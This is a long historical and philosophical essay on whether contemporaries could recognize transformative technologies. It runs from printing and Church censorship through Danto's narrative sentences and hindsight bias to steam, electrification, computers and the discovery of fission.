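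Berthold called printing a divine art and was proud that it had begun in Mainz, but he said that vain and greedy men were abusing it. He thought German was too poor a language to convey Greek and Latin theology. He also asked how "ignorant and unlearned men and women" could find the true sense of Scripture. He shared Filippo's fear about lay readers and had the authority to act on it in a province that included Augsburg and Strasbourg.

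His order dealt with translations, so it did not cover a theologian who wrote in German from the start. He also badly underestimated the work involved. In a letter sent with the order, he asked Frankfurt's city council to have "one or two doctors" examine all the books at the city's fair.

Innocent VIII extended licensing to the whole Church in November 1487. The Catholic Encyclopedia reports that his bull "remained unheeded" and names only the archbishop of Cologne as having published it. Alexander VI reissued it in 1501, but only for the provinces of Cologne, Mainz, Trier and Magdeburg. He limited it to questions of orthodoxy and apparently did not extend it to public and private morals, according to History of Information's *Pope Alexander VI Confirms & Expands Censorship*.

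Leo X issued a more ambitious decree on 4 May 1515, which IntraText's *On printing books* reproduces in English. He welcomed that people could now own many books at small expense, and hoped this would produce scholars who could convert unbelievers. But he had heard complaints that printers were selling translations and other books that contained errors of faith or damaged the reputations of important people. From then on, nobody could print anything without signed approval, which outside Rome had to come from both the local inquisitor and the bishop (or his delegate).

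A printer who disobeyed would have his books burned, pay a hundred ducats towards St Peter's basilica in Rome, lose the right to print for a year and be excommunicated. Leo was also raising money for the basilica through an indulgence, and German printers were producing the certificates.

### Luther's pamphlets, 1517–1521

When Luther attacked that indulgence in October 1517, the rules already covered him. Leo's decree applied everywhere, and Wittenberg lay in the province of Magdeburg, one of the four that Alexander had singled out. Magdeburg's archbishop, Albrecht of Brandenburg, was also archbishop of Mainz and was running the indulgence campaign in Germany, so he had a strong reason to enforce the rules.

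The rules hardly slowed the printers. Pettegree, in *Print and the Reformation*, counts 65 original works by Luther in the three years after the Ninety-five Theses, about half of them under eight pages long and many in German. By April 1521, printers had issued 615 editions of his writings, an average of one every two days. Pettegree estimates that Wittenberg later produced about three million copies in 2,721 editions, or about 1,100 copies per edition. If the early editions were that large, nearly 680,000 copies of Luther's works were in circulation by the spring of 1521. Dickens's estimate of well over 300,000 sold by 1520 is therefore plausible and may be low.

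Luther's pamphlets also spread in a way that the people who wrote the licensing rules had not anticipated. A publisher of expensive Latin books usually printed one large edition and shipped it across Europe, so an official could hope to stop it at the source. Pamphlets were easier to spread by sending a single copy to another city, where a printer could reset the text and have it on sale within two days. No bishop and inquisitor could read and sign for a work that quickly, and a ban in one city did not stop printers in the next.

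Church leaders had some reason to think printers were on their side. Half of the books published between 1450 and 1520 were Bibles, sermons, service books or devotional works, and indulgences were the best commission a printer could get. Melchior Lotter of Leipzig printed the manual for confessors in the St Peter's indulgence campaign. In 1518 he printed the first Catholic attack on Luther and two editions of Rome's condemnation of his teaching on indulgences. In 1519 he agreed to send his son to Wittenberg to print for Luther, with better type than the town had. Leading printers in Augsburg, Basel and Nuremberg also went from printing indulgences to printing Luther's works within four years.

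Leo banned Luther's writings on 15 June 1520, more than two and a half years after the Theses. This was a normal pace for the papal court. Innocent VIII had taken about eight months to prohibit Giovanni Pico della Mirandola's nine hundred theses, printed in Rome itself. The case against a book that the Hebrew scholar Johannes Reuchlin published in 1511 did not end until eight days after the ban on Luther. But a delay that had once let a few hundred copies circulate now allowed hundreds of thousands.

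In May 1521 the emperor Charles V outlawed Luther in the Edict of Worms and ordered people to burn his books. But Charles relied on princes and city councils to enforce the order, and many did not want to. Luther's own ruler, Frederick the Wise of Saxony, hid him in a castle. When Strasbourg began censoring print in 1522, its first target was a satire of Luther, according to the University of Oregon.

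### Presses and Protestant cities

Contemporaries on both sides of the Reformation credited the press with Luther's success, but cities where people wanted printers may also have been cities where people wanted reform. In *Printing and Protestants*, Rubin (2014) tried to separate the effect of the press from that of existing demand for reform. He concluded that a city with a press by 1500 was at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600.

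In the working version of the article, Rubin (2011) recorded whether each city in central and western Europe was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. He adjusted for each city's size, political status, university, bishop, trade links, and distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate reform. With these adjustments alone, a printing press made no clear difference in 1530 but raised the chance that a city was Protestant by 9 percentage points in 1560 and 11 in 1600.

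Rubin then used distance from Mainz as an instrument, as Dittmar did for city growth, and the estimates rose to 52 points in 1530, 44 in 1560 and 29 in 1600. He attributes the large increase to the Church's own demand for print. Presses went to places where the Church was strong, and those places resisted the Reformation, so a simple comparison misses much of printing's effect. The decline in the estimates over time is consistent with the growing importance of armies and princes as the century went on.

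The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size. Anything else that made places near Mainz receptive to reform would inflate the estimates. Rubin reports weaker results with another statistical method, including an effect for 1600, the year in his published headline, that is slightly negative and could be zero. He also finds no link between distance from Mainz and city growth in the sixteenth century, which supports his use of distance as an instrument but fits poorly with Dittmar's results.

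A bishop in 1500 could not have seen this danger by looking at where the presses were. Across Europe as a whole, cities with presses were if anything slightly less likely to become Protestant, because so many were in Italy and other countries that stayed Catholic. Many of the presses he knew of would have been printing books for the Church.

### A familiar threat on a new scale

Churchmen recognized the danger of heretical books early because they had long dealt with it. Synods at Tarragona in 1234 and Oxford in 1408 had already restricted Bible reading in everyday languages. From 1342, professors in Paris could not give a lecture to the booksellers until the chancellor and the theologians had examined it. Berthold and the popes applied these methods to the new trade of printing.

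Rulers and the Church also knew that popular religious movements could grow without print. In 1476 a shepherd and musician named Hans Böhm preached near Würzburg against the clergy, taxes and differences of rank. His crowds reportedly reached up to 40,000. The authorities arrested him and burned him at the stake. Someone who remembered Böhm could reasonably have expected to deal with Luther the same way.

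To recognize a change in scale, they would also have had to notice that the old methods could no longer keep up. At Venice's rate of about 170 editions a year before 1500, a single examiner would have had to finish a book every two days. Leo's decree required two signatures on each book, given free and without delay, but made no provision for extra staff. According to the Alexander S. Lawson Archive's *May 4*, the decree also caused confusion outside Rome, because one inquisitor might condemn what another had accepted.

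The Church saw at least some of the change in scale. The Catholic Encyclopedia explains that checking books in advance became necessary only when printing put so many into circulation, and Leo mentioned the "great number of books" that people could own. Popes and bishops understood that it was too late to burn a text once hundreds of copies had left the shop. But they did not work out how many texts there would be, or what would happen if printers and city governments refused to cooperate.

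Francis I of France briefly treated the press itself as the danger. In October 1534 Protestants put up printed posters against the Mass in Paris and several other towns. The following January the king banned the printing of books in France, on pain of hanging. He gave way within weeks and proposed to let twelve approved printers work in Paris instead. He had not considered how much his own government, courts and scholars depended on printing.

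By 1559 the Church was regulating the printing industry as a whole. Earlier popes had mostly banned particular books or required a licence for each new one. Paul IV's Index banned everything by the writers it classed as the worst offenders, whatever the subject, and even future books from printers who had produced heretical works. This was too severe to last, and the revised Index of 1564 required booksellers to keep an exact list of their stock and bishops to have shops inspected. A bookseller in Brescia complained in 1568 that books on sale one year were fit only "to throw to the fish" the next. The Church's rules were now hurting the trade, more than a century after Gutenberg's Bible and four decades after Luther's Theses.

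Enforcement mattered more than the wording of the rules. Charles V could not suppress Luther's books in Germany, but in the Low Countries, which he ruled directly, printers had to disguise them as ordinary devotional works and leave off their own names. Pettegree finds that by Luther's death in 1546, most of his followers in the Low Countries, France and England had either fled or conformed. History of Information's *Pope Leo X Decrees the Most Stringent Papal Censorship Before the Reformation* quotes the historian Rudolf Hirsch, who doubted that censorship ever wiped out an idea completely. His claim is hard to test, because a text that censors completely destroyed would leave no trace. But these countries show that rulers could hold back a printed movement for decades if they acted early and controlled the territory.

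### The Ottoman Empire

Many histories report that the Ottoman sultan Bayezid II banned printing in the 1480s, on pain of death, and that his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. If so, a ruler saw the danger of the press before it had much effect anywhere, and kept it out. Muslims in the empire did not run a press until the 1720s, when Ibrahim Müteferrika received the sultan's permission to print in Turkish.

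The evidence for the ban is poor. Nobody has produced the text of either order, and the historian Kathryn Schwartz has traced the story to European writers, including André Thevet, who published his account in 1584. Jewish printers were working in Constantinople by the early sixteenth century, so if there was a ban, it did not apply to everyone. In 1588 Sultan Murad III protected European merchants who imported printed Arabic books, which would be odd if his predecessors had found print itself intolerable.

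The economists Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin accept that sultans restricted printing in Arabic script. They argue that the sultans relied on religious scholars to legitimize their rule, and that print would have weakened those scholars. Their argument could explain a ban, but it is not evidence of one. Other possible explanations for the delay include a large and well-organized body of scribes, limited demand for printed books, and the difficulty of casting type for a script whose letters join and change shape. Without a surviving order, historians cannot tell whether the sultans feared the press or had little use for it.

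## What nobody could have known at the time

Some of what early witnesses to printing missed had not happened yet, so they could not have seen it however closely they looked. The American philosopher Arthur Danto made the best-known argument for this limit in a 1962 article and a 1965 book, *Analytical Philosophy of History*. How much we can fairly expect of contemporaries depends on how widely his argument applies.

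### The ideal chronicler

Danto imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens, including what people are thinking, and immediately writes it down. In 1618 Protestant nobles in Prague threw three Catholic officials out of a castle window, which set off a war. The chronicler would have recorded who pushed whom, and why. But he could not have written "the Thirty Years War began today", because nobody knew the war would last thirty years.

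The sentence "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" refers to two events, as van den Akker explains in *Knowledge and Narrative* (2025). It describes the start of the war, but it is true only if the war also ended in 1648. A chronicler who knew everything up to the present and nothing after it could not have known in 1618 that the sentence was true. Danto called such descriptions narrative sentences. In another of his examples, a man plants a prize-winning rose. A neighbour can watch him plant it, but nobody can know that it is a prize-winning rose until the judges have decided. Words such as "began", "anticipated" and "gave rise to" often mark a narrative sentence.

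Historians routinely describe events by referring to what happened later. Danto concluded that living after the events makes historical knowledge possible, and that even a perfect eyewitness would lack it.

"The printing revolution began in 1450" is also a narrative sentence. Even a chronicler in Mainz who knew everything Gutenberg did and hoped for could not have recorded the start of a revolution, because the revolution consisted of what printers, readers and rulers did over the following century or more. The word "incunabula", from the Latin for "cradle", also describes early printed books by what came later. To someone buying one in 1480, it was the most modern kind of book. Similarly, when Bacon gave his verdict on printing in 1620, the Thirty Years War was in its third year, and nobody could yet have called it by that name.

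*What did Danto show?*, a recent paper that criticizes Danto's influence, argues that people can miss an event's significance for two reasons. Sometimes the future is still undecided, as it was in Prague, and sometimes all the evidence is already there but people lack the concept they need to understand it. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley, and neither noticed the scored rocks and perched boulders that a glacier had left all around them. Darwin later wrote that the valley's history was as plain to see as that of a burnt-down house. Astronomers likewise had photographs of black holes before anyone recognized what the photographs showed.

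Observers of printing in 1450 could not have foreseen the Reformation, because Luther had not been born and nothing had yet determined that a quarrel over indulgences would divide the Church. By the 1490s, scholars were already comparing printed texts side by side, but nobody had described this as something the press had made possible. Someone could in principle have worked that out by thinking harder, so it is more reasonable to fault contemporaries for missing the effects of comparison than for missing the Reformation.

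### Whether significance can be probable

Danto's argument rules out certainty about an event's significance, but to act, people usually need to know only whether something is likely. Danto also made a stronger claim, that nobody can have any historical knowledge of the future. In *Danto's Dialectic*, Haddock examines Danto's two arguments for this claim and finds that neither proves it.

Danto first argues that a statement about the future is not yet true, and nobody can know what is not true. Haddock replies that this assumes the truth of a claim can change over time. If someone said in December 1980 that Argentina would invade the Falkland Islands, we can understand the claim as "Argentina invades at some time after December 1980", which does not become true on a particular day. *Philosophy of History Confusing Properties, Relations, Truth, and Knowledge* defends a similar view, following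 the logician Gottlob Frege. The dispute makes little difference to contemporaries. On either view, nobody in 1618 knew how long the Thirty Years' War would last, but people could have made sensible bets on it.

The second argument is that knowledge of the future would defeat itself, because people who knew what was coming could prevent it. Haddock accepts a limited version of this, that a belief does not count as knowledge if someone could easily make it false, even if it turns out true. But there are many beliefs about the future that nobody could easily make false, so Danto's argument limits foreknowledge but does not rule it out.

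A pope who learned in 1480 that the printing press would help divide the Church might have acted on the warning, and if he had prevented the split, the warning would have been wrong. Nobody had comparable power over the price of books, which depended on competing printers in many cities. Forecasts of printing's direct effects, such as lower book prices, were therefore more reliable than forecasts of its effects on politics and religion, even for someone who understood both equally well.

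Haddock also notes that Danto counted every statement about causes as a narrative sentence, including "the striking of the match caused the lighting of the match". Someone who sees only the strike cannot yet know that this sentence is true, but if the match is dry, they have excellent reason to expect a flame. Whether we can predict an event therefore depends on how much experience we have of similar events, not on the kind of sentence we use to describe it. People have struck a great many matches, but Europeans in 1450 had no earlier printing press of their own to learn from.

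The evidence for a forecast also differs from the evidence that later confirms it. Van den Akker's example is Danto's own book. A reader in 1965 may have had good grounds to predict that it would become a classic, such as its reception that year. The new edition of 1985 is evidence that it did. Contemporaries have only the first kind of evidence, which is weaker but still useful.

In *Defeating the Ideal Chronicler*, Virmajoki (2025) objects that Danto's thought experiment confuses an event's properties with its relations to other events. Fatherhood, for example, is a relation that we cannot discover by examining a man before his child exists, though his age and marital status may make it more or less likely. Similarly, even a better observer could not have found the significance of Gutenberg's press in the workshop, because it depended on later events. The speed of the press was at most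 a reason to expect large effects.

How predictable an event is also depends on how precisely we describe it. The philosopher Louis Mink, quoted in *What did Danto show?*, observed that we may predict that a famine will make people migrate, but not how many will go, when, or where. He thought "every event may be predictable under some description". In 1480 nobody could have predicted that a friar in Wittenberg would sell hundreds of thousands of pamphlets, but someone could have predicted that cheap books in German would make it harder for the clergy to control what people believed. Filippo de Strata and Archbishop Berthold both feared something close to this.

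Danto's argument is therefore weakest against the broadest forecasts. Someone can be right about the scale of a technology's effects without being able to name them, as Bacon was. So being unable to name the effects is not by itself a good reason to expect small ones, although their scale can still be hard to judge.

*What did Danto show?* concludes that Danto's argument has almost no practical importance, because everyone already knows that some questions have to wait and that later ideas may overturn present ones. This is a little too dismissive. The paper also finds that, in Danto's cases, more information about the present does not help us explain an event's significance. This matters to anyone who delays a decision to collect better data, because more data may improve an estimate of the odds, but some uncertainty will remain until the events happen.

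### Two million diplomatic cables

*Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people recognize historic events, using 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies exchanged between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of them, or 0.09 percent, for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official collection of documents on American foreign policy. The researchers could therefore compare what diplomats treated as important with what historians selected.

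The researchers built a score from the markings on each cable, because the diplomats had not rated the cables for historical importance. Two historians familiar with the period read hundreds of cables and chose 22 markings to count. A high level of secrecy, for example, raised the score, as did the label "Cherokee", which meant the president or secretary of state should see the cable. Labels for routine business lowered it.

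The score contained useful information. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events of the time, such as the Iranian Revolution and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. But across the whole collection, the highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely to be selected than the lowest-scoring ones.

The researchers then used a statistical model as the ideal chronicler. They trained it on the text of cables from 1973 to 1978, as well as their markings, to recognize the kinds of cable historians had chosen. They tested it on about 322,000 cables from 1979, of which historians had selected 168.

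| Method | Selected cables found (of 168) | False alarms | Share of its choices that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from diplomats' markings | 17 | 753 | 2% |
| Statistical model | 27 | 173 | 14% |

Both methods did far better than chance. A random selection of 770 cables, the number the diplomats' score flagged, would probably have included none of the 168. But the score missed nine-tenths of the 168, and nearly all the cables it flagged were false alarms. The model found ten more, with less than a quarter as many false alarms, but still missed 141.

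The two methods also made different mistakes. The score's most confident errors were nearly all secret cables, often about sensitive contacts with foreign leaders, that had mattered at the time but later lost their importance. The model was more likely to miss cables that looked trivial. It gave one of its lowest scores to an unclassified administrative message about a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. Historians later included the message as part of the history of gay rights. The review had already begun in 1979, but historians' views of what was important changed afterward. This is an example of the second difficulty in *What did Danto show?*, because the model could not have learned from the earlier selections that such a message would matter.

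Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was largely right, but that some things about history can be predicted. Matthew Connelly, a historian on the team, told Scientific American that he saw "a kind of narcissism of the present" in how readily people call events historic.

His remark goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Diplomats marked a cable urgent because someone needed to read it that day, whether or not historians would want it in forty years. The official collection is also an imperfect standard, because its editors could not read two million cables and often chose one to represent many. The researchers found that 83 of the model's 173 false alarms were about the same subjects as cables it had correctly chosen. If we count those as correct, more than half of its choices were right.

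The result also depends heavily on how many unimportant cables there are. The researchers used a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a method misses few of the selected cables and raises few false alarms. When they mixed the selected cables with an equal number of others, the diplomats' markings scored 0.86. The score fell to 0.33 with fifty unimportant cables for each selected one, and to 0.05 with the whole collection.

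Recognizing a transformative technology is probably easier than picking out the important cables among two million, because far fewer inventions compete for attention. If one prominent invention in fifty proves transformative, the score of 0.33 is probably a better guide than 0.05. The comparison is loose, because inventions differ from cables and we can learn little from six years of American diplomacy about effects that take a century. But it suggests that contemporaries can do much better than guess, although they still miss a good deal and raise many false alarms.

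### Hindsight bias

We may also be too hard on people in the past because we know what happened next. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in three experiments, published in 1975 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

In the first experiment, students in Israel read a short account of an unfamiliar episode, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Each of the other four groups also read a final sentence that presented a different outcome as what had really happened, so three of these groups received a false ending.

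Students who were given no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8 percent, on average. Those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2 percent. False endings also raised the estimates. Students who believed that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome a probability of 38.4 percent, compared with 21.3 percent among students given no ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across the different episodes. In every one, students who read an outcome thought it more likely than students given no ending did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

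The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won thought this mattered a great deal, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought it mattered much less.

In the second experiment, Fischhoff told students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Knowing the outcome still raised their estimates of its probability by 9.2 points. In the third, he asked students to guess how others who did not know the outcome had answered, and their estimates rose by 8.7 points. The students could not set aside what they knew, and assumed that people without that knowledge would have judged the outcome similarly. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was.

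People also misremember their own forecasts. Early in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked students to estimate the likelihood of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao, on President Nixon's coming trips to China and the Soviet Union. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

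FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments. The successful one repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a moderately large effect. Both failures came from studies that also looked at symptoms of depression. Hindsight bias is probably real, but we should not use ten percentage points as a standard correction when judging the past.

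In the history of printing, we single out Filippo's fear about lay readers from his other complaints because we know about the Reformation, which the doge could not have foreseen. If the press had instead made worship uniform across Europe, historians would probably quote the Melk abbots as the people who had understood it, and Filippo as a copyist who was afraid for his income. Hindsight can therefore make one witness look wiser than he was and make others look foolish. A fair judgement is harder still because, as Eisenstein points out, scholars who depend on print struggle to see its effects.

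Fischhoff thought it "both unfair and self-defeating" to blame people for errors that were bound to happen sometimes when information was poor. It is self-defeating because someone who thinks the past was obvious has no reason to change how they make predictions. But hindsight bias does not excuse every mistake. Even without knowing how the Reformation ended, we can think Leo X was slow to ban Luther's works, because printers had been selling them openly for more than two years when he did so in June 1520.

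### What a contemporary can still do

People can make useful forecasts about a technology even when they cannot know how it will turn out. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the American failure to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor. She concluded that since nothing will provide certainty, "our plans must work without it".

Forecasters can make their forecasts conditional. In 1480, it would have been reckless to predict that lay readers would leave the Church, but reasonable to predict that more people would interpret Scripture for themselves if printers went on selling Bibles in German and nobody stopped them. Conditional forecasts also avoid the problem of self-defeating warnings. If the authorities had stopped the sale of German Bibles, the forecast could still have been right, though nobody could have tested it. The authorities could also have learned from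 it what their decision depended on.

Forecasters can also give ranges instead of single figures. An observer in 1480 might have said that by 1500 a book would probably cost between a tenth and a half of its 1450 price. The later estimate of a two-thirds fall lies within that range. For printing's effect on religion or learning, an honest range would have run from almost nothing to a great deal. Even a range that wide would have corrected anyone who assumed that the press was only a cheaper way to copy books. A range should also leave room for effects that nobody has yet thought of, since people who listed printing's consequences left out some of the largest.

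The third method is to write down in advance which signs would change the forecast. In 1473, when printers in Rome and Venice were failing, an observer could not tell whether printing was a passing craze or a good invention with poor distribution. If it was a craze, few people would replace the printers who failed, but if distribution was the problem, new firms would take over and output would recover. Someone who had written this down in 1473 could have checked it by 1480 and become more confident that printing would last.

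To learn whether printing would matter outside the book trade, the observer would have needed other signs, such as governments and churches starting to rely on printed forms, or people who had never owned a manuscript buying books. Another advantage of a written record is that it stays the same after the event, unlike the memories of Fischhoff's students.

How strong the evidence needs to be depends on what someone plans to do with it. Risi and colleagues think that a version of their model designed to miss as little as possible might find more than 80 percent of the cables historians chose, but with more false alarms. Historians could accept the false alarms because an unnecessary cable takes only a few minutes to read. Similarly, a bishop in 1480 could have sent someone to visit the local print shops each year on fairly weak evidence, but he would have needed much better evidence to justify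 closing them.

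## Whether steam, electricity, computers and nuclear fission were recognized

People who watched printing spread had no economic statistics and no economists. If that is why they foresaw so little, people in later centuries should have done better. Leading economists lived through the start of the industrial revolution in Britain, Americans in the 1980s had detailed national accounts, and physicists in 1939 could calculate much of what nuclear fission might do.

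### What economists expected of the industrial revolution

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, who wrote in Britain between the 1770s and the 1820s, did not expect growth to last. Wrigley explains their reasoning in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*. All production needs labour, capital and land. Labour and capital can increase, but the supply of land is fixed, and almost everything then came from the land. More people needed more food, more cloth needed more sheep, and more iron needed more wood for the furnaces. As the economy grew, farmers would have to use poorer land or work the good land harder, so extra labour and capital would produce less and less, and growth would slow and then stop. Ricardo thought the "laws of nature" made the resulting fall in profits permanent.

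The Netherlands was a recent example that supported them. About 40 percent of Dutch workers were in farming in the 1670s, the share England reached by 1800, and the Dutch economy then stalled. Smith thought Britain was following the same path, and Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, thinks he was right.

The economists missed the importance of coal, which gave industry a source of heat that did not compete with crops for land. British ironmasters were already using it, so the mistake was more a failure to notice existing evidence, as when Darwin missed the marks of a glacier, than a failure to predict the future.

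Wrigley concludes that contemporaries could hardly perceive the industrial revolution. An ordinary man in the 1790s knew about the revolution in France, but would have been astonished to hear that he was living through one. Mokyr, in *Editor's Introduction*, calls the idea that contemporaries were unaware of the industrial revolution "simply and patently false". In 1814 the Scottish merchant and statistician Patrick Colquhoun wrote that nobody could contemplate the past thirty years of British manufacturing "without wonder and astonishment", and he credited steam engines and textile machinery. A year later the mill owner Robert Owen wrote that the spread of factories was giving the population a new character. Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of his *Principles* because he was concerned about its effect on jobs.

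The two historians disagree less than they seem to. Colquhoun saw the direct effects, and Owen and Ricardo saw some of the indirect ones. But Mokyr accepts that nobody in 1815 could tell whether the progress was temporary, and without knowing that, nobody could judge its overall scale. Whether people noticed the change also depended on where they lived. Mokyr points out that Jane Austen, whose novels don't mention it, lived mostly in the south of England, far from the mills.

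James Watt patented his improved steam engine and Richard Arkwright his spinning machine in 1769, 45 years before Colquhoun was writing. The term "industrial revolution" became popular only after Arnold Toynbee's lectures on the subject appeared in 1884. Historians long credited the term to two French-speaking writers of the 1830s, though David Landes has traced it back further.

### How much growth there was to see

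In 1962 the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British income per head began to rise much faster after 1785. In the 1980s and 1990s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley reworked the figures and found much slower growth. Javier Cuenca then argued that they had gone too far. Mokyr sets the estimates side by side, in percent per year:

| Period | Income per head (Deane and Cole) | Income per head (Crafts) | Industrial output (Crafts) | Industrial output (Cuenca) |
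|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.44 | 0.3 | 0.62 | – |
| 1760–1800 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 1.96 | 2.61 (from 1770) |
| 1800–1830 | 1.61 | 0.52 | 3.0 | 3.18 |
| 1830–1870 | 1.98 | 1.98 | – | – |

Harley's own figure for industry is lower than either of the others, at 1.6 percent a year from 1770 to 1815.

On Crafts's figures, output per head rose by 29 percent between 1760 and 1831, compared with 87 percent on Deane and Cole's. Wrigley points out that they agree on the size of the economy in the mid-nineteenth century, so if growth was slower, national output in 1760 must have been larger than Deane and Cole supposed, by about 60 percent.

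If Crafts is right, income per head grew more slowly from 1760 to 1800 than from 1700 to 1760. Even an economist in 1800 with perfect figures would then have found no acceleration in living standards, so it is hard to blame Smith and Malthus for not seeing one.

Clark (2000), in *Too Much Revolution*, went further and used farm rents, wages and prices to argue that English agriculture had improved very little. This lowered the estimated rise in income per head between 1760 and 1860 from 65 percent to 31 percent. But his estimate implies that farm output per person fell sharply while people were getting richer, even though poor families at the time spent more on food when their incomes rose. Clark partly answers this difficulty by noting that farms had also supplied fuel and raw materials, which coal and imports could replace.

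The main reply to Crafts and Harley came from Cuenca, who argued that cotton prices fell faster than they had assumed, so output must have risen faster. His correction roughly doubles their later estimate of industrial growth, but raises growth in the whole economy only from about 1 percent a year to 1.4 percent. Over the forty years to 1801, when the population grew by about 40 percent, income per head would have risen by roughly 25 percent at his rate and 6 percent at theirs. Crafts and Harley answered that his prices would make the cotton industry of 1770 far larger than anyone had thought.

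Peter Temin objected on different grounds, pointing out that Britain kept exporting linen, glass, buttons, soap and candles, which suggests that progress was not confined to a few famous industries. *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?* concludes that the gradualists have won the argument about total growth, and notes that a later revision found growth only a little faster than they had estimated.

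Mokyr uses a simple example to show why even a dramatic change in some industries would have taken so long to appear in the national totals. If modern industries make up a tenth of the economy and grow by 4 percent a year while everything else grows by 1 percent, the whole economy grows by 1.3 percent at first and by only 1.39 percent ten years later. The modern industries take about 74 years to become half of the economy. Starting from 1760, they would reach half in the 1830s, roughly when growth in the national figures speeds up.

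The change was obvious in the modern industries. Annual output growth rose from 1.4 percent before 1760 to 7.6 percent over the next four decades in cotton, and from 0.6 to 4.1 percent in iron. In leather, a traditional trade, it rose only from 0.25 to 0.57 percent. Colquhoun was right to be astonished by the factories, even though the economy as a whole showed little change. The same contrast had appeared with printing.

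Steam power spread slowly. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) reports an estimate that without Watt's engine, Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower. The country had about 35,000 horsepower of steam in 1800 and 1.7 million in 1870, and for a long time water power remained cheaper for most users. Steam added noticeably to growth only in the railway age, after 1830.

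### Electric motors and the redesign of factories

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark appeared in the New York Times Book Review on 12 July, according to Stand-Up Economist's *Solow's computer age quote*. American businesses had bought computers for years, yet productivity was growing slowly, and economists spent the next decade trying to explain why. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviewed the common explanations, including the argument that computers were not everywhere, because they made up only a small share of the economy and of its capital.

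The economic historian Paul David thought the problem was timing. His *Computer and Dynamo* compared the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity, as two inventions around which whole systems of production had to form. According to History News Network, light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But in 1900 a thoughtful observer would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. According to figures from David's 1990 article, cited in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3 percent of homes had electric light at the turn of the century, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. Devine (1983) found that steam still supplied around 80 percent of that power.

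A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts that drove every machine by belts. Owners stacked the work on several floors to keep the machines near the engine. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe how electricity changed this in two steps. Owners first adopted group drive, in which motors turned sections of the old shafting and each section drove a group of machines. This left the factory much as it was. Later they adopted unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, in a lighter building that didn't have to support shafts. Materials moved through faster, and workmen could alter one department without stopping the rest.

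Owners had good reasons to wait. Their old factories still worked, and electricity from the regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. Electricity's share of factory power then rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. Productivity in American manufacturing, measured as output relative to labour and capital together, had grown by less than 1 percent a year for three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

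Changes in the labor market also contributed to the growth of American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had more reason to reorganize work and keep experienced staff. Crafts, using David and Wright's results, attributes a little less than half of the decade's annual manufacturing productivity growth, 2.4 percentage points, to unit drive (giving each machine its own electric motor). The forty-year delay partly reflects American conditions, so we should not expect every new technology to take that long.

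Contemporaries would have found it hard to choose the right signal of electricity's importance. The share of power from electric motors rose tenfold between 1900 and 1919, but productivity had barely responded by then. The best early evidence would have been the first factories designed around unit drive, because they showed what electricity could do when the building's layout did not limit it. Few existed before the 1920s, and no national statistics covered them.

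### How the computer paradox ended

American productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s. Crafts reports estimates that computers, software and communications equipment added about 0.7 percentage points a year to American growth from 1974 to the mid-1990s, and more than twice as much in the late 1990s. Productivity gains outside the production of this equipment also added more, 1.13 points a year compared with 0.51 before, and much of the improvement came from industries that used the equipment heavily.

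In 2001 some economists still suspected that part of this was only a boom. But Crafts argued that there had never been much of a paradox. Even before 1995, computers had contributed more to growth than steam had at any time before 1860, and about twice as much as electricity had before 1919. He thought the puzzle was why economists had expected more, sooner. His comparison somewhat favours computers, because statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, but not those of steam engines or motors.

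David's analogy held up well, but it was weaker evidence in 1990 than it looks now. Productivity statistics can stay flat for decades whether a technology needs forty years to raise productivity or never will, so they could not have shown which kind of technology the computer was. David could, however, point to the redesign of workplaces as a mechanism that made a delay plausible.

Solow's remark also shows that people can recognize a technology before anyone can measure its effects, because by 1987 they were already talking about a "computer age".

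### Fission: from a laboratory to the president in ten months

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that firing neutrons at uranium produced barium, a much lighter element. Over Christmas, Lise Meitner, who had fled Germany, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus must have split in two. They calculated that each split, which Frisch named fission, released about 200 million electron volts, compared with a few electron volts for the most energetic chemical reactions.

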